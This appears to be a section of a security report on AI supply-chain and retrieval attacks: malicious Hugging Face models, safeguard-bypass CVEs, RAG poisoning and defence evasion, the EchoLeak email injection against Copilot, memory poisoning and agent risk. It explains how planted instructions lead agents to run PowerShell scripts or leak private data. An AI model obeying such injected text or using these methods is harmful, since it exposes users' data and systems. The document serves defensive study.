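| Repository code | A configuration entry naming Python files | Those files, if the developer allows remote code | The account running the program that loads the model |
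| Chat template in a sandbox | A Jinja template | Text formatting only, until a person or agent acts on the model's output | The person or agent that acts |
| Chat template without a sandbox | A Jinja template | Python code, when the server renders the template | The account running the server |

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of a header. The header lists each block of weights with its number type, its dimensions and its start and end positions in the file. Everything after the header is numbers. A loader can check each entry with simple arithmetic:

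end − start = (product of the dimensions) × (bytes per number)

A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers must occupy 4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes, which the loader copies into memory. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so a file can't use one to run code when loaded, as a pickle file can.

A repository can store its weights in safetensors and still include Python files that run when a developer allows remote code. *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, a report by 黃 for the Hong Kong news site HK01, cites a warning from the company Spectrum Security about templates, the separate files that models depend on for their conversation format. An attacker can alter these files, even though the safetensors format does not allow extra data at the end of a file. A learned backdoor also survives conversion to safetensors because it consists of numbers, like any other weights.

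### A trust check that ran before the load

Flaws in diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, could let repository code run even when a developer had not allowed it. The security company Zafran published the details on 27 July 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, developers download the library about seven million times a month, and it runs in production systems.

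The library was meant to refuse custom code unless trust_remote_code was on. It fetched a model in two requests and checked the configuration file from the first, but the code that ran depended on what the loader found later. Anything that made the loader find custom code the check had not detected therefore bypassed the safeguard.

One flaw, CVE-2026-44827, came from how the library built a filename. When a developer supplied no custom pipeline, the loader inserted Python's empty value, None, into the name and looked for a file called None.py. The check used a different code path and ignored that file, so a repository containing None.py could pass the check and still run its own code.

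CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing. The attacker had to change the configuration after the first request finished and before the second began, a gap that Zafran measured at about 0.3 seconds. The victim also had to be downloading the model for the first time. The number of downloads an attacker could expect to catch with each change is:

expected catches = first-time downloads per second × 0.3

A repository with 10,000 first-time downloads a day receives about 0.12 per second, so each change would catch about 0.035 downloads on average, and the attacker would need about 29 changes to catch one. This method is poor for targeting a chosen company but workable against anybody who uses a popular model, which is why Zafran thought a brief change followed by a reversal could succeed statistically.

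Three more variants, grouped as CVE-2026-44513, had the same cause. One of them bypassed the check when the library loaded a copy already on the computer. Zafran reported the first two flaws on 19 March, and Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, on 1 May. That version moved the check to the step that loads the Python code, which is the point where the code would run. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models, and said the company's security team had acknowledged it.

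Infosecurity Magazine reports no attacks that used these flaws. An attack would have come from a hostile model repository, but it would have exploited an ordinary programming error in a software package. A dependency scanner could have warned about that error once it had a public CVE number.

### Malware campaigns on Hugging Face in 2026

On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository's page was a near-exact copy of the page for Privacy Filter, a genuine OpenAI model. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run start.bat on Windows, or loader.py on other systems. The script displayed fake training output, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and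 ran it in a hidden window. After further downloads, a program collected browser passwords, session cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. The attack worked only on Windows. Because the command was stored on another site, the attackers could change it without changing the repository.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatically generated patterns. The download count therefore can't be used to estimate the number of victims.

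This attack did not depend on anyone loading a model, and a fake printer driver could have carried the same script. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes an even clearer example from late November. Attackers created at least 3,501 demonstration pages on Hugging Face. The pages led visitors to a fake download site, where they were told to paste a command into Windows. Both campaigns abused a platform that hosts models, but a count of attacks through model files should exclude them.

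The GGUF campaigns are harder to classify. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reported that the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. It found five malicious models, about one per 655,000 repositories, with 2,428 downloads between them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that Malspark examined 572,184 chat templates without running them.

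Two of the five models came from an account called Mir2k and were downloaded 1,946 times in total. The attacker had attached a Windows remote access trojan, a program that gives an outsider control of the computer, to the end of each file. Software that runs GGUF models stops reading after the last block of weights, so the models worked normally. The templates were harmless at first, but on 26 November, four days after creating the repositories, the attacker replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted that command into PowerShell, the Windows command line, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it. Anyone who had downloaded either model before then had the trojan but not the template that supplied the command.

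Three models from another account, timdedid, contained no trojan, but when a user's message included the words "What is", their template inserted a fake system instruction to download a script and run it through PowerShell. An ordinary chat program couldn't carry this out, but an agent with access to PowerShell could, with the permissions its owner had given it. This is a form of prompt injection in which the hostile text comes from the model's own file. Researchers did not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

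Malspark's title overstates its findings by counting downloads as victims. ThreatRoundup explains that loading any of the five files does nothing by itself. The download count doesn't show how many people pasted the command or gave an agent permission to run one.

Accounts of the takedown also leave some uncertainty. Malspark found all five models online on 27 November. Two days later, Cornelißen queried Hugging Face's interface and found all five disabled (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). 黃 dates the removal to 29 November and gives a final total of 2,807 downloads. Ollama's library still had a copy of one timdedid model that day, and its page showed 173 downloads.

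The campaign that the software security company JFrog reported on 24 November did use code that runs during loading. According to ThreatRoundup, an account uploaded a fake version of Meta's Llama model that combined all three ways of running code. Its configuration pointed to Python files containing a credential stealer, two pickle files held the same code, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox. The stealer copied environment variables and access tokens for Kubernetes, a system that manages software on groups of servers, and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company watching for connections to unfamiliar sites could easily miss this upload, because a server that downloads models contacts Hugging Face anyway.

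JFrog concluded with high confidence that the malware came from ARTEX, an AI agent built for offensive security work, under the direction of an unidentified person. The agent tested the model on its own machine fourteen seconds after the upload and published its own API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a second model, this time without weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no data stolen from outside victims.

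A smaller case in March had also involved a file that ran code when loaded. Ali (2026), in *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, found a repository that was labelled as a Qwen2 language model but contained only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file. Loading the file opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can run commands on the victim's machine. The file had been online for three days and had 108 downloads.

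| Case | What starts the malicious code | Is loading the model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | Loading the pickle file | Yes, unless the loader restricts pickle |
| Fake Privacy Filter, May | A user runs a script | No |
| Fake Llama model, November | Loading with remote code allowed or pickle unrestricted, or rendering the template without a sandbox | Yes, with those settings |
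| Mir2k models, November | A user pastes a command from the model's reply | No |
| timdedid models, November | An agent follows an instruction inserted by the template | No, but ordinary use can be, if the agent can run PowerShell |

### Flagged models in ordinary projects

Malspark found five malicious models, but Protect AI's Insights DB, a security database integrated with Hugging Face, listed 16,977 flagged models in January 2026. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied how developers use the flagged models.

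The two counts differ mainly because flagging a file and calling it malicious require different evidence. A scanner can flag a file for containing a function call that could run a command. To call the file malicious, somebody has to work out what the command does and judge its purpose. The flagged model that appears most often in code is one of Hugging Face's own test models, which developers use mainly in automated tests. Security researchers also upload harmless demonstrations. *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (l33tdawg, 2024) relays a JFrog report on roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions, most of which appeared to be benign proofs of concept.

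Demonstrations can be hard to tell apart from attacks. JFrog's researchers told Help Net Security that demonstrations usually avoid causing harm, but some models that looked like experiments opened working reverse shells. The two counts also cover different threats. Malspark looked for hostile templates and hidden data in GGUF files, while the database covers dangerous deserialization, backdoors built into a model's structure and unsafe operations that run during use. Malspark's five should not be taken as the only malicious models on the platform, nor the 16,977 as that many attacks.

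Nguyen and colleagues searched GitHub for the exact names of the flagged models. They found 3,757 of the names (22.1%), mentioned 21,313 times across 5,040 repositories. A mention doesn't prove that a program loads the model, so they examined the code around the names. They selected 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, leaving out test files, and converted each into a graph of how data moves through the program. An algorithm extracted the patterns that recurred most often around a flagged name, and 195 remained after the researchers removed those contained in larger ones.

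None of the 195 patterns included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin. Many had an "if" statement before the load, but for practical purposes such as choosing a model or testing whether the computer already had a copy. This method finds common habits, so it could miss a check that only a few careful projects perform. The researchers say their result does not mean that validation is entirely absent.

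They also found 553 places where the code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its weakness. Of these, 533 involved deserialization. In 272 of those, the loading function offered no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer had omitted or disabled an available one. Separately, 48 calls explicitly allowed remote code. Some of the 261 may be safe, because PyTorch 2.6 and later versions restrict pickle even when the developer omits the setting. Whether an attack would succeed depends on the installed versions and the file's contents.

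These findings complicate the claim that incidents begin outside application code. A hostile pickle file would be the origin, but a line that disables a safeguard is a weakness in the organisation's own code that enables the attack, and a reviewer can see it. Attackers can also succeed without a hostile model file. Nguyen and colleagues mention an attack on Ultralytics YOLO, a popular package for recognising objects in images. The attackers changed the package's loading and downloading code to run cryptocurrency-mining malware before any model loaded, so programs using the package would have been at risk even if their model weights were harmless.

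### Scanning, signing and bills of materials

A pickle scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and compares the functions they name with lists of dangerous ones. This can fail when the scanner and the loader interpret a file differently. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had not flagged. The attackers had deliberately broken the pickle data partway through. Python ran the instructions in order, so the malicious code started before the loader reached the break. Picklescan reported an error at the break but missed the dangerous functions before it. The attackers had also compressed the files in an unusual format that PyTorch could not open by default. Hugging Face removed the models and improved the scanner, but screenshots suggested the models had been online for more than eight months.

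A scanner also has to examine the right part of the repository. Antivirus and pickle scanners did not flag the live Mir2k files, according to ThreatRoundup. Malspark has since released a free tool, gguf-radar, that checks templates and looks for data after the weights. A warning may not stop a download either. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes pickle files that collected sensitive information when PyTorch loaded them. Hugging Face had already flagged them as unsafe, but anyone could still download them. Stricter blocking would also have to account for false alarms, which can outnumber real attacks when malicious models are rare.

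Cryptographic signing addresses a different problem, namely whether a file is the one its publisher released. The publisher computes the file's hash and uses a private key to produce a signature from it. Anyone with the matching public key can then perform a check:

Verify(public key, hash(file), signature) = valid or invalid

A valid signature means that someone with the private key signed exactly these bytes. As with a plain hash check, verification fails if anyone has altered or replaced the file. But it doesn't check what the file does when a program opens it. Mir2k could have created a key pair and signed both trojan-carrying models, and every user's check would have succeeded. Open-OSS could have signed the fake Privacy Filter, and the signature would have protected only users who knew to expect one from OpenAI. An honest publisher can also sign a poisoned model without knowing it.

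A hash can identify a file that somebody has already analysed. Cornelißen confirmed that the model on Ollama was malicious without downloading it, by comparing its published hash with one in Malspark's report. The match proved that the files were identical, and Malspark had found the evidence that the file was harmful by examining its template.

An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts of an AI system, such as its models, the base models they came from, datasets and software packages. It is mainly used to find affected systems after a warning. Nguyen and colleagues cite lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment classification model that scanners flagged for running code through pickle. The model appears in 449 GitHub repositories and 82 hosted applications, and developers have fine-tuned it into 24 other models, only four of which have moved to safetensors. Five of the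 repositories also distribute it inside ready-made software packages for servers. A company that installs one of these packages may not know that it contains the model. With an accurate bill of materials, the company could search its systems for the model's name.

The list depends on the information its author supplies, and an attacker would leave the trojan out. Nguyen and colleagues consider current versions immature for recording security and provenance. They propose linking the lists to machine-readable records of vulnerable models, so that a warning about one model would also apply to models derived from it. Tools for ordinary software packages already warn developers about known flaws and can lock a package to a specific hash. For models, Hugging Face recommends that developers pin a fixed version, but its libraries do not require it, and the researchers found no equivalent mechanism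 to warn developers whose code loads a flagged model.

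## Retrieval indexes and stored memory

A company can scan its model files before installing them, but its retrieval index changes whenever someone files a ticket or edits an article. In laboratory tests, attacks that add documents to an index usually succeed, and researchers have demonstrated an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Recorded real-world cases are milder. One accounting assistant showed customers information about other businesses, and dozens of companies have tried to plant advertising in assistants' memory.

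### How an index chooses passages

To build an index, software splits each document into passages, or chunks, often a few hundred words long. A whole manual would take up too much of the model's context and cover too many subjects for one embedding to represent well. The index stores each passage with its embedding d. When a question with embedding q arrives, the software scores every passage by cosine similarity, q·d / (|q||d|), and adds the k highest-scoring passages to the model's context.

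Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough to show how a planted ticket can displace a genuine article. Suppose the customer's question about her cracked hopper has the vector (4, 3), with length √(4² + 3²) = 5. The help article on transit damage has the vector (24, 7), with length 25. Its score is (4 × 24 + 3 × 7) / (5 × 25) = 117/125 = 0.936. The assistant retrieves three passages (k = 3).

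| Passage | Vector | Score | Rank before the attack | Rank after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted ticket | (15, 8) | 0.988 | Not in the index | 1 |
| First old hopper ticket | (12, 5) | 0.969 | 1 | 2 |
| Second old hopper ticket | (3, 4) | 0.960 | 2 | 3 |
| Transit damage article | (24, 7) | 0.936 | 3 | 4 |
| Cleaning guide | (5, 12) | 0.862 | 4 | 5 |

The planted ticket pushes the article into fourth place, so the model answers without the company's rules on transit damage. The attacker did not need to edit the article or know its contents. Some indexes use the dot product q·d without dividing by the vectors' lengths, which favours longer vectors. The article would then rank first with 117, but the planted ticket would come second with 84 and still reach the model.

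### Two conditions for a poisoned passage

An attack with a poisoned passage works only if the passage is among the k passages retrieved and then changes the model's answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, called these the retrieval and generation conditions and designed an early attack to meet both. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI, and has a language model write a passage of about 30 words that supports the false answer. The attacker then puts the question at the start of the passage, which makes the passage more similar to the question and so more likely to be retrieved.

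The researchers tested the attack on three public question sets, with databases of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. They chose 100 questions from each set and added five poisoned passages per question. The attacker could not read the database, query the model or examine the retriever. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions from Natural Questions, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS-MARCO. Without the attack, it answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

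Simpler attacks on the Natural Questions dataset tested the two conditions separately. Passages that contained only the question always reached the model, but produced the false answer 3% of the time. Passages that supported the false answer but left out the question made up about half of the retrieved passages and produced it 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, leaving out the question made no difference, and the attack succeeded every time.

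The main test gave the attacker a large advantage. The system retrieved five passages, as many as the attacker had added, and on Natural Questions about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. The model therefore rarely had a genuine passage to compare them with.

### Newer attacks and defences

Later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) allowed the attacker only one per question and still reported better results than earlier methods. The passage describes the correct answer as outdated and the false one as current, so genuine passages that disagree with it seem old. *ToxicRAG* (2026) adds several supposedly independent authorities and an invented account of how the fact changed. However, success rates on standard question sets may exaggerate the danger. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*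 (2025) compared 13 attacks and found them much less effective on expanded versions of the same datasets.

Many defences look for signs of manipulation in the retrieved passages. TrustRAG groups passages by their embeddings, because passages written to support the same false answer tend to resemble one another. RAGuard looks for improbable wording and for passages unusually similar to the question. *Divide and Doubt* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack designed to avoid such checks. Four of its five passages support the false answer in different styles and with different arguments. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer.

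The paper compared this attack with PoisonedRAG on 100 HotpotQA questions, using three open-weight models. An attack counted as successful only if the response contained the false answer and not the correct one. The table shows the average success rate over the three models when the attacker had no access to the retriever.

| Defence | PoisonedRAG | Divide and Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 91% |
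| SeCon-RAG | 2% | 26% |
| TrustRAG | 2% | 29% |
| Astute RAG | 48% | 63% |
| RAGuard | 6% | 64% |
| RobustRAG | 68% | 70% |
| InstructRAG | 79% | 81% |
| RAGDefender | 92% | 91% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 93% | 92% |

SeCon-RAG and TrustRAG stopped almost all PoisonedRAG attacks and a smaller majority of the new attacks. Two other defences made hardly any difference to either attack. The new attack's average advantage was about 7 percentage points on Natural Questions and 14 on HotpotQA.

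Combining defences doesn't necessarily help. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a three-layer defence that reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG's published passages from 79% to 1%. The researchers then removed the question from the start of each passage and gave the documents plausible titles. This version succeeded 56% of the time without a defence and 62% of the time with all three layers running. All 500 altered documents passed the first layer.

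Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, suggest that many published defences perform well because of how researchers prepare the poisoned passages. They reviewed 21 evaluations and confirmed that eight used passages containing the exact target question. Another five used passages easy to recognise by their length or repetition. When they deleted the question from PoisonedRAG's passages, the retriever still returned 93% of them, but the share that RAGuard missed rose from 19% to 76%. They tested their own reimplementation of RAGuard, so the original software might perform differently.

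A filter meant to block poisoned passages can also discard good ones, which may make an assistant less useful to customers. In tests on four document collections, Kumar and Sahaym found that TrustRAG's first stage rejected about 24% of genuine documents, and a filter that looks for contradictions rejected 42%. Twelve of the 21 evaluations they reviewed did not report this rate for the settings a company would use.

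Counting only successful attacks can also hide new errors that a defence introduces. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran each question with clean and poisoned passages, with and without a defence. Some defences prevented certain attacks but caused the attacker's answer to appear in other cases. A simple text match can also count a response as a successful attack when the model mentions the false answer without endorsing it.

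Some defences work during retrieval. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) tested two against an attack that repeatedly swaps words to bring a passage closer to a question. With one retriever and no defence, the attack's success rose from 16% after 30 rounds of swaps to 90% after 100, while either defence kept it at 6% or lower. But this attack optimises the passage's wording for the retriever, and a plausible passage that happens to match the question may not show the same signs.

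All of these attacks require an attacker who can add or edit documents in the index. The coffee company's customers can do so by filing a ticket. An attacker can also publish a web page or edit Wikipedia, though the change has to stay up until the operator collects it. If only staff can write to an index, an outsider would first need to compromise an account. The studies also use target questions chosen in advance, whereas a real attacker must guess what people will ask, unless he asks the question himself, as the refund thief did.

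### EchoLeak, an email that became model input

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails, files and chats, so anyone who could email an employee could add text to the material that Copilot searches. In January 2025, the security research group Aim Labs used this route to build an attack, later named EchoLeak, and reported it to Microsoft. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the group's researchers called the technique an "LLM Scope Violation".

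Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the data would travel:

1. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. It has no attachment or malware and looks like normal business correspondence.
2. The employee later asks Copilot about something at work. The retrieval step finds the email and adds it to the model's context along with internal documents.
3. The model follows the instructions and writes sensitive details from the context into the web address of an image in its reply.
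4. The employee's browser or email program loads the image automatically. The request carries the details to the attacker's server.

Researchers call the attack zero-click because the employee doesn't have to click anything, but it works only if she asks a question that retrieves the email. To make this more likely, the attacker could send a long email that the index would split into many passages, or several emails matching questions that employees often ask. Aim Labs called this "RAG spraying", according to techwormom.pages.dev.

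Microsoft had safeguards against parts of this attack, but each had a gap:

| Safeguard | Intended protection | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection classifier | Block text that gives Copilot hostile instructions | The instructions seemed to address the human recipient |
| Link filter | Remove links to outside sites from Copilot's replies | The filter missed a link format that stores the address separately from the visible text |
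| Content security policy | Stop the browser from loading images from unapproved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch content from outside addresses |

The email also asked Copilot not to mention the email, so the reply would not list it as a source. The employee might see only a broken image. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, considers the case an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen other products. The danger arises whenever a system can access private data, reads text from an attacker and can send data out. In Copilot's case, blocking the outgoing request would have protected the documents even if the model had followed the email's instructions.

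Microsoft began work on a fix in the spring, completed it on its own servers in May 2025, and published the vulnerability as CVE-2025-32711 on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. Reddy and Gujral say that Copilot now removes the overlooked kind of link and embedded images from incoming external content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to limit Copilot's use of messages from outside the organisation.

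EchoLeak shows that an attack through retrieved text could work against a production system, but nobody has reported an attacker using it against a real victim. Microsoft said it had seen no exploitation, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists exploitation as "none" in its assessment, which is included in the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025).

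An EchoLeak attack would have begun with an email, but the link filter and Teams service involved were ordinary software. The CVE record classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special characters or commands in output passed to another component. An analyst sorting vulnerabilities by these categories would group EchoLeak with conventional injection flaws, even though the hostile content entered through retrieved text.

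### When an index loses document permissions

An index can expose private information without any hostile text. In a company's file store or ticket system, each document has a list of people who may read it. The indexing software may copy the text without the list, and the search then ranks every passage by similarity alone. When the coffee company's customer asked about her cracked hopper, the assistant retrieved two tickets from other customers. If either contained a name and address, the model could have included them in its reply.

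Even if the software copies each file's permissions into the index, the copies can become outdated. If the index updates them once every 24 hours, an employee who loses access to a file may still get answers from it for up to 24 hours. Checking the original file would not reveal the problem, because its permissions have already been changed.

In January 2025, Sage Copilot, an assistant from the British accounting software company Sage, showed some customers information from other businesses, the kind of error that lost permissions can cause. Sage took the assistant offline for several hours after a customer reported the problem, according to Futurism. IsDown's *Outage in Sage* (2025) reproduces a status notice showing an interruption of about six hours on 13 January for customers in the UK and Ireland. Sage called it a minor issue that had shown "unrelated business information to a very small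 number of customers", and said it had exposed no invoices. Neither the statement nor the notice gives a cause, so an index that ignored permissions is only one possible explanation.

A year later, on 21 January 2026, Microsoft identified a related fault that let Copilot Chat process emails labelled confidential in users' Sent and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* quotes an advisory that attributes the fault to "a code issue". The restriction existed in the mail system but had no effect when Copilot selected its material. The advisory doesn't mention any customer seeing another's messages.

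Data can also leak between customers through a connector, which lets an assistant request data from another service. TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that a bug in the work-management company's connector exposed some customers' data to other users. The three cases show that AI features can bypass customer boundaries or confidentiality rules without an attacker. The Microsoft and Asana cases began with software faults, so they count against the claim that incidents usually begin outside code.

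The usual protection is to check permissions when the user asks the question:

results(q, u) = the k highest-scoring passages that user u may currently read

Ideally, the software applies this restriction before it selects the top k passages. If it selects five and then removes four that the user isn't allowed to read, the model receives only one, even if the index contains other useful passages the user could read. The check also has to use current permissions from the original system, because a copy made the previous night would miss any changes since then.

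### Memory that an assistant writes for itself

Many assistants can save information from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft (2026) lists preferences about writing style, details of past projects and explicit instructions such as always replying formally. In effect, stored memory is a small index that the assistant writes to itself. Depending on the product, the software may add all the saved entries to each new conversation or search for the relevant ones. The model's input in conversation n then includes material from earlier conversations:

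context in conversation n = (system prompt, entries saved in conversations 1 to n − 1, retrieved text, user input)

An ordinary prompt injection lasts only while the hostile text is in the context. If the text causes the assistant to save an instruction to memory, the software may keep adding that instruction to new conversations until someone deletes it, even without the original page or email. An investigator who reads only a later conversation may see a normal question and what appears to be the user's own preference.

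Poisoning stored memory requires different access from poisoning a retrieval index. In the laboratory attacks on retrieval indexes, the attacker had to place documents in the index. With stored memory, the assistant writes the entry itself after reading the attacker's text. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) groups poisoned memory with poisoned documents because both can affect many later queries.

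In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to use AI assistants' memory for advertising. Its researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts intended to influence that memory. The prompts came from 31 real businesses, including a security vendor, in more than a dozen industries such as finance, health and legal services.

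The companies usually placed the prompts behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts included complete marketing descriptions. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including CiteMET, a package promoted as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

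Microsoft counted attempts but does not say how many people clicked or how many assistants saved the instructions. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a poorly chosen supplier is hypothetical. The findings show that companies use memory poisoning in practice, but not that it has caused serious losses.

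A recommendation that a company plants in an assistant's memory could later help an unrelated attacker. Microsoft notes that many of the recommended websites also contain comments or forums. If an assistant has saved a whole site as an authoritative source, it may give more weight to text that a stranger posts there.

### Controls on indexes and memory

The simplest control is a source allow-list, which limits where an index may collect documents from. The coffee company could index only its own help articles and keep customers' tickets in a separate index for staff. The thief's planted ticket would then never reach the refund assistant. This also excludes useful information, such as tickets explaining how staff solved an unusual problem. The loss is greater for an email assistant, because people want it to summarise messages from outsiders. Reddy and Gujral accept that excluding such messages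 would make Copilot less useful.

An allow-list of whole websites can still admit hostile text. Anyone can edit many Wikipedia pages, and a reputable company may publish unreviewed comments on its site. The operator can reduce this risk by collecting only particular sections or versions of a site, but someone then has to review the updates.

Permission checks protect private documents but do little against poisoned ones that the user is allowed to read. The EchoLeak email was in the employee's own mailbox, so a correct check would have allowed Copilot to retrieve it. SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, shows the same limit. *It only sees your slice* reports the security company Varonis's finding that one crafted link could make the assistant hand over material from a victim's mailbox, calendar and files. Copilot was using the victim's permissions, so the attacker in effect gained the same access.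 Microsoft says in *CVE-2026-42824* that it has fully fixed the flaw. Narrower permissions would limit how much a similar attack could reveal.

Document provenance helps a company decide how to treat each passage and find the source of a bad one. The indexing software can store the document's identifier, the account that supplied it, the time it arrived and a hash of its contents. It should get these details from the system that received the document, because an attacker can write any author or date into the document itself. Kumar and Sahaym also assume that an attacker controls every field a document declares about itself. With the stored details, the application code could exclude passages from outside the company when a question involves refunds. Labelling passages as untrusted in the model's context is a weaker protection, because the model may still follow them.

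Provenance records let a company that suspects an account find everything that account added to the index. Without them, staff would have to search for suspicious wording, and attacks that vary their style would be hard to find. The records don't establish that a passage is true, however. An honest employee can paste a false claim into a help article, and an intruder using that employee's account would leave the same author name.

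A company can remove a poisoned document from a retrieval index much more easily than a backdoor from a model's weights. The index stores each passage as a separate entry, so deleting all of a document's passages stops the index from returning them. Deleting only the original document may not be enough, because the indexing software might have split it into several passages, and a job that only adds new documents will leave those in place. Storing the document's identifier with each passage lets the software remove them together.

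If staff can't tell which entries an attacker changed, they can delete the index and rebuild it from sources they trust. They have to remove any malicious content from those sources first, or the next indexing run will restore it. They also need to check saved memories. An assistant that read the planted ticket could have stored the ticket's instruction as a separate memory, which would remain after the ticket index was rebuilt. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories, delete entries they don't recognise and consider clearing the memory after clicking a suspicious link. It also gives security teams queries that search email and Teams messages for such links, which can help them identify users whose assistants may need checking.

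## What models and agents do at runtime

Poisoned data, hostile templates and planted documents do most of their damage when a running model acts on them, and an agent can act without waiting for a person. Incidents can also begin at runtime, even if the training data, model files and index are sound, when somebody changes the agent's instructions or the agent does something nobody asked for.

### The agent loop

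The coffee company's assistant needed two calls to the model to grant a refund. An agent that writes software or researches a question may need hundreds. The scaffolding, the code between the model and its tools, runs a loop:

1. It assembles the context from the system prompt and the task.
2. The model returns an output, which may contain a tool call.
3. The scaffolding checks that the agent may make this call, and runs the tool.
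4. It adds the output and the tool's result to the context, and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model returns an answer without a tool call, or when the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The context grows with every step t:

context_(t+1) = context_t + output_t + result_t

Every result an agent receives becomes input to its next step, even if it contains text from strangers. A sentence on a web page that the agent opens at step 3 can still influence step 300, unless the scaffolding has trimmed it from the context.

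Permission checks usually look at one call at a time. Suppose the coffee company's staff use a second agent that can search customer records, save files and send email. An employee asks it to deal with the morning's messages from suppliers. One message, written by a stranger posing as the grinder's manufacturer, asks for the names and addresses of everyone who reported a cracked hopper, supposedly so that the manufacturer can post replacements.

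| Tool call | Why the check allows it | Entry in the audit log |
|---|---|---|
| Search customer records for cracked hoppers | Staff search these records every day | Successful search by the agent's account |
| Save the results as a spreadsheet | The agent may write to its own folder | File created by the agent's account |
| Email the spreadsheet to the sender | The agent regularly writes to suppliers | Message sent by the agent's account |

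Each call is permitted, but together the calls send the customers' addresses to an outsider. To prevent this, the software would have to track the data from one call to the next and identify the recipient as an outsider.

The audit log will contain three successful requests from the agent's own account, each with a valid access token. The attacker never logged in. The log would contain the same three entries if the manufacturer really had sent the email. The two cases differ in the text of the email and the reason for the request, which an ordinary audit log doesn't store.

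### Small risks over many steps

A long run gives an agent many chances to do something harmful. If every step has the same probability p of a harmful action and the steps are independent, the chance that all n steps are harmless is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one harmful action is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.1% and n = 500, this gives 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%.

| Steps | Chance of at least one harmful action if p = 0.1% | If p = 0.01% |
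|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 500 | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |

The values of p are illustrations, since nobody has measured a general rate of harmful actions per step. Real steps aren't independent either, because each one starts from a context that the earlier steps produced. A more accurate formula lets the risk change:

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

Here hₜ is the chance of a harmful action at step t if none has happened before it. That chance can rise during a run. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI found that its model remembered instructions less reliably in long runs and changed the training to address this. The chance can also fall, for instance when the agent finds evidence that it is working on the wrong system and stops.

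Harmful actions also tend to come in bursts, because an agent that has started on a bad plan often continues with it. If 1,000 runs of 500 steps each contain 500 harmful actions in total, the average rate is again 0.1% per step. If the actions occur independently, about 394 of the runs will contain at least one. If they come in bursts of 50, only 10 runs will, but each of those will be much worse. The simple formula is therefore useful as a warning about long runs, but it doesn't reliably predict how many will go wrong.

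### Hostile input and the Cline package

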